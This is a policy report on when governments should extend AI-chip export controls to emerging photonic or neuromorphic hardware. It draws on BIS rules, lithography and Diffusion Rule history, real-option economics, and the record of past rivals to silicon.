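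In a rule published on 5 December 2024, BIS (2024) introduced a control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. The compliance date was 31 December, and Chinese firms reportedly stocked up beforehand. Acting late does more lasting harm with lithography machines than with memory, because a machine can keep printing for years, while a stock of memory runs out as chipmakers build it into products. The machines China already has also weaken the memory control, since one lithography model, the NXT:1980i, can make HBM2e, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

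Chinese fabs have used this equipment to make useful chips, but not the best ones. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC made for Huawei, was the most advanced chip yet produced in China when it appeared in late 2025. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Kwang and Lee cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. That suggests the EUV block still holds Chinese chips back seven years later, although phone processors are only a rough guide to AI chips.

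A government that acts late can recover some of its control over machines already sold, because they need regular maintenance. In 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing equipment it had already sold. The two governments reached a handshake agreement, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the election that year, according to Fortune (2025). The United States had this option only because the machines were Dutch, and it would have no similar option for a photonic chip made on a Chinese production line.

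### Taking back a broad control

The AI Diffusion Rule is a recent test of whether a government can simply withdraw a control that turns out to be a mistake. The Biden administration published it on 13 January 2025 with immediate effect, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule required a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, put 18 countries in a favoured tier, limited how much computing power many others could import, and controlled the trained weights of some AI models.

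In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide system that would have required operators of the largest foreign clusters to invest in American data centres, but withdrew it within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until it issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, 18 months after its announcement. In that rule, BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

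Even the formal reversal was incomplete. Holland & Knight report that BIS removed the control on model weights and two licence exceptions, among other parts. But BIS kept one exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the provision that extends American jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

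The Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a new section of the regulations, as National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear to exporters whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, a year later, BIS confirmed that it did.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that year. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports one industry source's estimate of hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also thought purchases were "very likely at scale". But an Nvidia official said the company could not have shipped such chips, because the Commerce Department had sent it a letter requiring a licence. This makes the estimate doubtful,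 at least for the largest seller. BIS did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already bought, however, so any that went through in that year are still in use. The agency seems to have weakened a necessary control while trying to undo an unnecessary one.

The Diffusion Rule probably makes broad controls look easier to reverse than they are. No company had to comply with it, so foreign buyers had only a few months to plan around it. The satellite controls lasted about 15 years and had much greater effects after they ended.

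Some Chinese commentators claim, on thin evidence, that the chip controls on China have already had irreversible effects. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Later that year, observers quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* said that Chinese firms would keep replacing foreign chips whether the United States tightened or relaxed its rules. SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China. But Global Times is a state newspaper, and China gains if Americans believe that the controls no longer matter. The products that SMIC named as growing faster than expected were also power, specialty-memory and controller chips, not the processors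 that the controls target.

### The argument over timing in 2022

Rasser and Wolf supported the American controls of October 2022 but asked whether the United States should have spent more time persuading its allies. They thought it essential that the Netherlands and Japan follow with controls on manufacturing equipment.

The case for waiting was that a threat to cut off supplies gives the government leverage only until it carries out the threat. After that, the buyer has strong reason to find another source and much less to lose by refusing to cooperate. Acting without allies also uses up goodwill and lets foreign competitors take the sales that American firms give up. The case for acting was that a buyer who expects controls will stockpile, so the government loses leverage while it waits.

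Four more years of evidence support parts of both arguments. The Dutch controls arrived about 15 months after the American ones. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60 and 70% from early 2024 to early 2026, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов*. Some of that rise may be because other customers bought fewer machines, but China imported 90 machines of one model in a year, which is a lot. So China did stockpile, as the supporters of early action feared, but it did so after the United States had acted, and probably partly because of it. By moving first and alone, the United States showed Chinese fabs which machines they might lose next, while the Dutch were still free to sell them.

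The evidence on substitution is just as mixed. China began making its own immersion machines in 2026 and expected to deliver about five that year and 20 in 2027 (James 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*). Even 20 is less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i machines that China imported in 2025, and the quality of the Chinese machines is still unproven. The controls are not the only cause of this effort, since China launched its Made in China 2025 plan, which included semiconductors, in 2015, well before the United States restricted either EUV machines or AI chips. The controls probably sped up work that was already under way.

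If the United States had waited for the Dutch and Japanese, the controls might have stopped more chipmaking machines but let more GPUs through. We can't know which loss would have been greater. But the gap between the American and Dutch controls looks like a clearer mistake than either acting in 2022 or not acting sooner.

### Reacting to a rule before it exists

A control can change behaviour as soon as people expect it. Suppose a fab will need a machine in two years. Buying it now would cost an extra $5 million in financing and storage, and being unable to buy it later would cost $50 million. The fab should buy now if it thinks the chance of a control is above 5/50, or 10%. These figures are invented too, but they show why a rumour can prompt early buying. Even a small chance of a control justifies it if losing access would be very costly.

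Liu and colleagues may have seen this happen before the 2007 rule. Imports by the affected firms were already rising slightly faster than those of the comparison firms, and the researchers suggest anticipation could be the reason. The draft had been public for 11 months when BIS issued the final rule. The Diffusion Rule left four months between publication and compliance. By contrast, BIS made the remote-access rule public on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. This gave buyers almost no time to react, but companies could comment only afterwards.

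Sellers and investors also react. The satellite firms that changed their research plans did so to avoid developing products that would be controlled, and a start-up choosing what to build could do the same in response to a published draft. A foreign customer might choose a non-American supplier for a system it expects to use for ten years, even if the American product needs no licence today.

This affects all three plans for a hardware shift. Buyers have no reason to stockpile photonic chips that can't yet train a large model, so a government that waits would not face a rush for finished chips until the hardware was nearly competitive. It might face an earlier rush for production equipment and engineers, which are useful before the chips are. Preparing also has a drawback that the running example has so far ignored. If a government publishes a draft control and the conditions for it to take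 effect, investors can anticipate the control, and the draft will do some of the same damage as an early control.

### How much worse is it to be late?

The running example assumes that acting late is ten times as bad as acting needlessly. None of these cases supports that ratio, or any other. The losses from acting early are measured in dollars of lost sales, while those from acting late are measured in machines delivered and chips produced. Comparing them would require a dollar estimate of the harm that a rival could do with those chips, and none of the works discussed here includes one. The $13 billion that Chinese firms spent in two years shows roughly what the machines were worth to their buyers, but the harm to others may be far more or far less than that.

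The cases show which way some of the numbers could move. Maintenance limits or later rules might recover part of the loss from acting late, reducing it from 100 to 60. Broad control now would then have the lower expected loss only if the chance of a shift were above 10 / (60 − 20), or 25%, compared with 12.5% before. The satellite firms avoided controlled research, which suggests that the burden of an early control could also be larger than it looks. If that burden were 20 instead of 10, and the loss from acting late were still 100, the break-even would again be 25%. With both changes it would be 50%. If a government thought the harm from acting late was much greater than 100, its break-even could be well below 12.5%, and the historical record is compatible with all of these values.

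The EUV case is good evidence that acting late can be much worse than acting early when a technology has a strong chokepoint. One company made the machines, one government could withhold them, and the control took effect before China had received any. But the case may be weak evidence about hardware without a chokepoint. China already makes its own photonic chips, so a foreign government can't block the first delivery. An early American control on such chips could discourage American research, as the satellite controls did, while preventing very little harm.

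Neuromorphic chips probably still depend on the ordinary silicon supply chain, so the experience with GPUs and lithography should apply reasonably well. For photonic chips, the experience with satellites seems a closer match, unless large machines turn out to need a laser, a material or a packaging step that only a few firms outside China can supply. Finding such an input would change the case for early control more than a better estimate of the 5%, because it would determine how much of the harm a timely control could prevent.

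## When is waiting worth more than acting?

A government that can't tell whether acting late is five times or fifty times as bad as acting needlessly may want to put the decision off. Economists have worked out when that makes sense. They compare taking a costly, hard-to-undo step today with both never taking it and taking it next year, when people may know more. The option to take the step later has value, and a government that acts today gives it up.

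### What a government gains by learning first

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this to wild land. A government can develop a tract now or later, but it can't restore the land afterwards, and it doesn't yet know how much people will come to value it undeveloped. If the government expects to learn more, it should be slower to develop than a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest. Economists call the extra value of waiting the quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. If any of them is missing, the value is zero.

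The running example has so far left out learning. Suppose that the chance of a shift over ten years is 20% instead of 5%, split evenly between the two halves of the decade. Imposing broad control immediately has an expected cost of 10 + 20 × 0.2 = 14, and waiting has an expected cost of 100 × 0.2 = 20, so control looks better. But suppose the government will learn after five years, at no cost, whether a shift is coming in the second half. If one is, it imposes the control then, at a cost of 25, made up of 5 for half a decade's burden and 20 for the harm that remains. The expected cost of waiting falls to 100 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.1 = 12.5, which makes waiting better than immediate control. The reduction of 7.5 in the expected cost of waiting is the quasi-option value of the prospect of learning.

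*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this is not the same as the value of information in the decision as a whole. The best plan costs 14 without the learning and 12.5 with it, so the information is worth only 1.5. A ministry that claimed a gain of 7.5 would be exaggerating, because it would not have waited without the information. At the original 5%, waiting was already the cheaper plan, and the same learning would reduce its cost from 5 to about 3.1.

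### Which news matters

Ben Bernanke, later the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, turned the idea into a rule for firms that make investments they can't undo. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1983, a firm should invest now only if

cost of delay > chance that the next news reveals a mistake × expected size of that mistake.

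The right-hand side contains only bad news because a firm that learns the investment is even better than it thought would have invested anyway, so it gained nothing by waiting. For a government considering a control, the "bad" news would be that the new hardware has failed, because the government would then regret having burdened an industry for no reason. Everyone else would welcome the news that the control was unnecessary, so Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has called the policy version a "good news principle".

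Waiting can therefore become more attractive even when the worst case gets worse. This happens if the best case improves enough to keep the average the same, because the government then saves more by skipping the control when things turn out well. If only the worst case gets worse, delay does more harm on average. This is why raising the harm from a late response from 100 to 220 in the running example favours early control.

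Bernanke also pointed out that uncertainty does not affect the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. This seriously limits the argument that too little is known about photonic or neuromorphic chips to justify a rule, because ignorance is a reason to wait only if the government will know more when it reconsiders.

### How large a margin should the benefit have?

Bernanke's rule gives a condition for acting but no simple number. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found one by assuming that information arrives continuously. In one of their examples, a government plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently ruin the park, but the government can always postpone building it. They concluded that the benefits should exceed the costs by a definite margin before work begins. Their paper was published in a journal in 1986,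 and a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made the method standard.

Suppose that a control has a one-off cost *I* that the government cannot recover, and that its benefits would be worth *V* if the government imposed it today. *V* changes at random but grows by an average of *α* a year. Its volatility *σ* is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The government discounts future gains at the rate *r* and plans to act when *V* first reaches some higher level *C*, for a net gain of *C* − *I*.

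That gain comes only after a wait of unknown length, so the government has to discount it. The average discount factor is (*V*/*C*)^*β*, where *β* is the solution greater than 1 of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *αβ* = *r*.

The plan is therefore worth (*C* − *I*) × (*V*/*C*)^*β* today. A higher *C* means a larger gain but a longer wait. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives *C* = *β*(*C* − *I*), so the best level at which to act is

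*C** = *I* × *β*/(*β* − 1).

The fraction *β*/(*β* − 1) is the threshold multiple. Under the ordinary cost-benefit rule it would be 1.

Writers often replace the growth rate with the payout rate, *δ* = *r* − *α*, which is the return that the decision maker misses by waiting. If the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4%, then *α* is zero. With a volatility of 20%, the equation becomes 0.02 × *β*(*β* − 1) = 0.04, so *β* is 2 and the multiple is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. This means the benefit has to reach twice the sunk cost before the government should act. McDonald and Siegel were surprised that such ordinary assumptions could require so wide a margin. With the same figures, a project whose benefits just equal its costs today is worth a quarter of its cost to someone who can wait.

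The multiple depends heavily on the inputs:

| Discount rate | Payout rate | Volatility | *β* | Threshold multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

In the running example, the expected benefit of broad control is 80 times the chance of a shift, and the cost is 10. A multiple of 2 would require an expected benefit of 20, so the government should act only if the chance of a shift were at least 25%, twice the earlier break-even of 12.5%. But nobody has measured the volatility of the benefit from controlling photonic chips, and no market exists in which to measure it. The formula also assumes that the whole cost is sunk and that the benefit can grow without limit, though here it cannot exceed 80. The 25% threshold is therefore no better supported than the 12.5% one. The formula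 is still useful for showing that the government should require a wider margin of benefit over cost when it can recover less of the cost or expects to learn more by waiting.

Arrow and Fisher's option value includes only the value of what we learn by waiting. McDonald and Siegel's is broader because it also includes the saving from paying a cost later, which exists even when there is nothing to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines the relationship between the two.

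### Damage also builds up while the government waits

In the Everglades, only building the canal is irreversible, because it destroys the park. Regulators usually face irreversible effects whether they act or wait. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) uses the example of pollution. A rule that makes power stations install filters imposes costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait. But pollution that accumulates in the meantime may stay for decades, which is a reason to act. An ordinary cost-benefit test ignores both effects, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

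In his main example, eliminating a pollutant costs $2 billion and would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. The government would act under the ordinary test, but it should wait because the right to act later is worth $0.78 billion. The example uses the discount rate, payout rate and volatility that give a multiple of 2, so the government should act when the yearly damage from each ton of accumulated pollution reaches $32, rather than $16 as under the ordinary test.

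That result assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If none did, the trigger in Pindyck's formula would be about $21. The multiple would still be 2, but permanent pollution does more harm over time, so the benefit of stopping it would reach the required level sooner.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how easily the better choice can switch between acting and waiting. In its example, the government can spend the $2 billion now or decide in ten years. Yearly damage is $20 a ton today, and after ten years it will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. A government that waits will spend the money only if damage rises to $30.

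| Version of the example | What waiting is expected to save | What acting now is expected to save | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant disappears at 1% a year, not 2% | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost after ten years | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

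In the original version, waiting is worth only $87 million more than acting. Acting becomes the better choice if the lasting damage is slightly greater or if the government can mostly undo the policy. The last row illustrates the good news principle. The worst case is worse than before, yet the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million because the government may find that it never needs the policy.

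*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) concludes that a regulator facing both kinds of irreversibility must watch two thresholds, one for the environment and one for the economy. Export controls face similar problems on both sides. The satellite controls led firms to abandon research that repeal could not restore, and the lithography machines that reached China are still making chips.

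The government that faced a 20% chance of a shift, and expected to learn the truth after five years, did better by waiting. That was because the calculation treated the whole burden of early control as sunk. Suppose instead that repeal ends the burden at once. The government can then control now and drop the rule in year five if no shift is coming. It pays 5 for the first five years and another 25 only if a shift occurs, so the expected cost is 5 + 25 × 0.2 = 10. That beats the 12.5 for waiting. The same method gives the chance of a shift above which early control is the cheaper plan:

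| What the government learns, and what repeal recovers | Break-even chance over ten years |
|---|---|
| It learns nothing in advance | 12.5% |
| It learns the truth after five years, and repeal recovers nothing | 23.5% |
| It learns the truth after five years, and repeal ends the remaining burden | 13.3% |

If a government can fully undo a control, the prospect of learning barely changes the decision, because it can use what it learns to repeal the rule as well as to impose it. The satellite case suggests that repeal would recover only part of the burden, so a realistic break-even would fall between the last two rows. The costs are invented, but the gap between those rows comes from how the government writes the rule, not from anyone's opinion of photonics. A control that has a fixed expiry date or exempts research would move the break-even towards 13.3%.

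### When the benefit arrives all at once

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the benefit moves in many small steps, so a government that keeps watching can act on the day the benefit reaches the threshold. A hardware shift may happen too suddenly for that. A company training a large model has little reason to buy an optical machine that does 20% less work per dollar than a GPU, but a strong reason to buy one that does 50% more. Steady laboratory progress could therefore suddenly change what buyers want, as could solving one hard engineering problem. If a rival hides its progress, as Rasser and Wolf warned, even a gradual advance would look sudden from abroad.

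The hardware would take longer to spread, since someone has to build and run the factories. My best guess is that its prospects would jump first and the build-up would follow more slowly, with the last chance for timely control somewhere between the two.

In the extreme case, a shift is equally likely to begin in any year and gives no warning. A 5% chance over ten years is then about 0.51% a year, because 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.0051. Timely control prevents 80 units of harm, so waiting one more year adds 0.0051 × 80 = 0.41 units of expected harm. If the burden of 10 units falls evenly over the decade, waiting that year avoids about 1 unit. The government should therefore wait, and should wait again next year because the figures will be the same.

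Control becomes worthwhile when the yearly chance of a shift exceeds 1/80, or 1.25%, which amounts to 11.8% over ten years. The ten-year figure is slightly below the earlier 12.5% because the yearly calculation leaves out the burden of control after a shift has come.

Waiting is better here because acting now would cost more than the expected loss, which is the same reason a homeowner turns down expensive insurance. The government would learn little by waiting. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a shift is impossible and a 50% chance that the true risk is 10% over the decade, for an average of 5%. After five years without a shift, it should still think it about 49% likely that the risk is real. By Bernanke's rule, waiting therefore has almost no option value.

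Under a slow drift, a government can reasonably wait for better evidence before acting, but under a jump, the evidence may not improve until the shift has begun, and the government can easily act too late. The case for waiting then depends entirely on the yearly saving of 1 and the yearly risk of 0.41. Both figures depend on assumptions about timing, so changing those assumptions could overturn the decision.

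The saving of 1 assumes that the burden stops when the control stops. If the whole burden of 10 were sunk on the first day, postponing the control for a year would save only the interest, plus a small amount for the chance that a shift comes first and the government never imposes an early control. At a discount rate of 4%, the total saving would be about 0.43, almost the same as the 0.41 at risk, so controlling next year would be barely better than controlling now. Never controlling would still cost less than controlling at either date, at 5 against roughly 11.

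The yearly risk is 0.41 only if every year is equally dangerous. If the first eight years carried no risk and the whole 5% fell in the last two, the yearly risk would be zero for eight years and then about 2, twice the yearly burden. A government that knew this would wait eight years and then impose controls, at a total cost of about 3, compared with 5 for waiting throughout. The overall probability is 5% in both cases, so learning when a shift could come may be worth more than estimating that probability more accurately.

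Economists have studied jumps of a slightly different kind. McDonald and Siegel consider a case in which the benefit can drop to zero without warning, ending the opportunity to invest. They found that a higher chance of such a drop has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so it lowers the margin an investor should demand. A yearly chance of 0.51% would reduce the multiple from 2 to 1.92, and a chance of 5% would reduce it to about 1.6. Pindyck likewise says that the random catastrophe in one climate model only raises the effective discount rate.

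Both results understate the effect of a hardware shift. In McDonald and Siegel's version, the jump is only a danger to the opportunity. Here the chance of a jump is also the whole reason for having the control, so a higher chance makes the control more valuable and waiting more dangerous.

### The case for not passing AI bills

Rinehart (2025) applies the option argument to AI law in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. He starts from the "pacing problem", the worry that technology moves faster than law. Rinehart thinks that in new markets this gap is often a reason to wait, though many people treat it as a reason to legislate quickly. Regulators have a real option, because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. On this argument, a new rule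 is beneficial only if its gains also make up for the lost flexibility.

He adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned. By his count the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and agencies can also use consumer protection and product recall powers. He admits that waiting keeps the regulator flexible but creates uncertainty for companies, which is why some of them lobby for federal rules. But he thinks badly designed state laws would be a worse way to provide certainty.

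His argument is sound when waiting brings information and still allows action later. Many ordinary AI harms meet both conditions. If a hiring program discriminates, applicants complain, courts hear the cases, and legislators learn what a law needs to cover. A law passed two years later still works on the next hiring program. Dikos (2007) gives an example of haste from shipping, where national and international rules required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Dikos accepts that this may improve safety, but argues that it removed the chance to develop designs that might have protected the sea better for less money. Regulators writing a hardware control today could make a similar mistake by defining the wrong kind of chip.

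The information condition fails if the important facts stay hidden or arrive together with the harm. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which would require someone to monitor the technology. A government that leaves the rules unchanged and employs nobody to do this keeps its flexibility but lacks the knowledge to use it well. Rinehart's advice about existential risks is therefore closer to preparing than to waiting, as this report uses those terms.

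A government that waits can lose the option to control hardware later if buyers already own it or if it comes from factories outside the government's jurisdiction. While the government waits, existing law also provides less protection for optical chips, which the control list covers poorly, than for hiring programs.

A government that waits may also keep the option to act but take too long to carry it out. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, studied this problem for power stations, which take from about a year to build for a small wind farm to ten years for a nuclear plant. They found that when the delay is long, an investor should give much less weight to volatility and much more to the trend in demand, because what matters is demand on the day the plant opens. They also review models in which a construction delay weakens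 or reverses the usual case for waiting, although the reversals are small and occur only under particular conditions. BIS took about 13 months to revise its chip entry. A government with that lag should compare the control's cost with the state of the hardware a year from now.

Rinehart's essay leaves out Pindyck's point that damage can be as irreversible as regulation. He answers critics who say the risks are too high to wait by pointing to existing legal tools, but he does not count the harm those tools would fail to stop. Winter and Bullock's case for preparing amounts to another reply to Rinehart. An investor can exercise a financial option with a phone call, but a ministry without engineers or draft rules has no such option to regulate later, whatever its legal authority.

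Rinehart may still be right about the bills he had in mind. His conclusion may well hold for photonic chips too, since the running example also favours waiting over broad control at a 5% chance of a shift. But that is because the control costs more than the risk, which would stop being true if the risk rose enough, and we couldn't detect that change from a general argument about flexibility.

### Does knowledge arrive unaided?

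Arrow and Fisher assumed that information comes with time, whatever the decision maker does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". Later models describe the learning in more detail but mostly keep the assumption.

*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) extends Pindyck's pollution model to a government that does not know whether the damage from each unit of pollution is trending up or down. The damage either rises or falls by an average of *α* a year, and random shocks with volatility *σ* obscure the trend. The government starts with an initial probability that damage is rising, and updates it continuously by Bayes' rule as it observes the damage. Its beliefs move at a speed proportional to 2*α*/*σ*, so the government learns quickly if the two possible trends are far apart and the shocks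 are small.

The best policy in this model is to act as soon as the belief passes a threshold that rises over time, so a government that has watched for longer should demand more certainty before it acts. Greater volatility delays action on average, as in the older models. A wider gap between the two trends also makes the future more uncertain in the everyday sense, but it brings action forward, partly because the government finds out sooner which trend is real. If photonic chips would either overtake GPUs within a few years or never come close, early test results should show which fairly quickly. If they were likely to end up either slightly better or slightly worse than GPUs, a government could watch for years and still not know.

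But this model assumes that the government observes the damage constantly and at no cost, and that nobody tries to mislead it. These assumptions are generous even for pollution, and they are plainly wrong for chips under development in another country. The model also assumes that the government can adopt the policy only once and can never repeal it, which makes waiting look better than it would if repeal were possible.

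Sometimes information appears only because somebody else has acted. *Wait and See* (Stokey, 2016) describes an earlier model in which investors learn about a change in conditions from the results of previous investments. When conditions change, everyone may wait for a time instead of investing. Large AI companies could likewise all wait for someone else to train a model on photonic chips. A government watching them would then see no failures or successes, and it could mistake the lack of trials for a lack of progress.

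Developers can also decide what outsiders see. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies that choose both when to upgrade their products and how often to publish results. In the model, a company goes quiet shortly before a major change, so the published record is least informative when observers most want to know what is coming. The paper is theoretical, concerns product releases rather than regulation, and proposes tests of its predictions but does not run them. The companies in the model also announce their quiet periods, so observers learn nothing from the silence itself. A laboratory working under export controls would have no reason to make such announcements.

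No published model seems to cover whether to extend export controls to hardware that is not yet competitive. Such a model would need to include damage that is hard to reverse, a control that is only partly reversible, the possibility of a sudden technological jump, and information that depends on what the government does. The last could favour early action, because exporters who need a licence must tell BIS what they are selling and to whom. Even with a light control, the government would learn something about who is buying photonic chips and how well they perform. A government that waits has to pay to get that information another way.

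## How much warning would a new kind of chip give, and what is monitoring worth?

How much a government should spend watching for a hardware shift depends on how likely a shift is and how early its signs would appear. The history of computing, which includes many failed rivals to digital silicon and several false alarms, is a rough guide to both.

### Past rivals to silicon

*On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory* (Fowler, 1997) reviews 40 years of attempts to replace silicon logic. Fowler, an emeritus fellow at IBM, lists six technologies that had failed: Esaki diodes, magnetic cores, Gunn devices, light sources paired with light detectors, parametrically excited circuits, and Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches. He also lists ten newer candidates, including single-electron transistors and all-optical logic, and considered all of them flawed for mass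 use. IBM and General Electric had tried and dropped an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron (Mody, 2016, *Between research and development*). None of these 17 technologies has become a mainstream replacement for digital silicon. *The Long-lived Transistor* (Keyes, 2009) likewise found that nothing had displaced the transistor in half a century.

The number 17 means little because it depends on how finely we divide the ideas. *Rebooting Neuromorphic Hardware Design* (2020) has its own list, which adds carbon nanotubes and graphene. Counting decades is more useful. Silicon displaced germanium as the main transistor material around 1962, and six full decades have since passed without a shift. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives 1/(6 + 2), or 12.5% per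 decade, which is also the break-even probability in the running example. Another common rule adds half a success and half a failure and gives 0.5/7, or about 7%. Even if the true rate were 39% per decade, six decades in a row would pass without a shift about 5% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with the invented 5% and with much higher rates.

The record may also understate the chance of a shift in AI hardware. Fowler and Keyes were explaining why silicon had succeeded, so they had no reason to search for technologies that nearly replaced it. They also applied a harder test than an AI accelerator has to pass. Fowler wanted any new logic device to amplify its signal, so that it could drive several others, and to reset that signal to a fixed level. An AI accelerator can leave those jobs to digital chips and use light or analogue circuits only for multiplication.

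People have expected silicon to reach its physical limits before, so the same expectation today doesn't show that the next decade will be unlike the last six. *Cold numbers* (2019), a history of superconducting supercomputers, uses the term "presumptive anomaly" for a technology that works well but that engineers expect to fail under tougher conditions. Such an expectation is enough to start a search for alternatives, even if it turns out to be wrong.

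AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which covers technology more widely, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as ship size, and found substantial ones in 20. Ten events produced large, robust jumps. But the group mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so AI Impacts (2015) offers the results only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators calculated a rate of 42% for a set of promising categories, compared with an earlier estimate of 32%, but argued that the real base rate must be much lower because each category contains many technologies that never jumped. None of these figures measures how often a new technology gets past an existing control, and a jump in digital chips would count as a discontinuity but not as a hardware shift.

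### What outsiders could see of IBM's superconducting computer

IBM's work on Josephson junctions shows how differently insiders and outsiders can judge a technology. By 1967 IBM researcher Juri Matisoo had made a junction that switched in less than a billionth of a second. According to Mody, the programme that followed grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year by the early 1980s. The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid about a quarter of the cost because it wanted a faster machine for breaking Soviet codes.

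In 1980 IBM asked a team to predict how much silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson chips could overtake it. The team estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. It also found that silicon had improved more than anyone had expected when IBM's Josephson programme began. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to stop the programme, but IBM's research director gave it two more years under a new manager. A second study was clearly negative, and IBM cancelled the work in September 1983.

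Press coverage was much more optimistic. In October 1982, less than a year before the cancellation, *National Geographic* reported that IBM hoped to build a prototype within a few years. It described a refrigerated supercomputer ten times as fast as existing machines. Optical computing received similar coverage. Keyes recalls a 1985 *New York Times* article titled "Light, Not Electricity, Key to New Computers", and a 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline that asked whether optical computing was the next frontier or "just a nutty idea".

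Someone who could read IBM's internal studies would have had good reason to doubt the technology about three years before the public did. But access did not guarantee good judgement. NSA staff visited the laboratory regularly, and some were reportedly unhappy when IBM gave up. AT&T and Sperry ran their own Josephson projects, at about a tenth the size of IBM's, in case IBM succeeded, so a government that treated the three companies' investments as independent evidence would have overestimated the technology's prospects.

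### What the alternatives could do by late 2026

Developers have recently run well-known AI models on photonic chips, though only small or old ones. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter published details of a processor with four optical units, each working on a 128 × 128 grid of numbers. Physics World reports that it does 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and uses about 80 watts. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the processor has run the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT, a program that plays Atari games, and the small text generator NanoGPT on a dataset of Shakespeare.

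If the export rules counted every optical operation at full precision, this processor would have a TPP of 65.5 × 16, or about 1,050, which is below the main 3A090 limit of 4,800. The processor also relies heavily on ordinary electronics, which contain 50 billion transistors. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes how its optical parts sit on digital control chips made with a 12-nanometre process. The same review covers another 2025 accelerator with a single 64 × 64 grid and more than 16,000 optical components.

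Other photonic chips are much smaller. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a processor with nine inputs and three outputs. It fits in a standard server rack and connects to PyTorch, a common AI software library. Another research chip, *LightIN*, multiplies 4 × 4 grids with 6.22 bits of precision.

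Low precision is a common problem in optical computing because a light level is hard to set and read exactly. Six bits can distinguish only 64 levels, while 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports 6-bit multiplication at 128 billion symbols a second. The researchers combined the optical hardware with digital processing to get 12-bit answers to a physics problem. Low precision may be acceptable for running some trained models, but it is a bigger obstacle for training, which depends on many small corrections.

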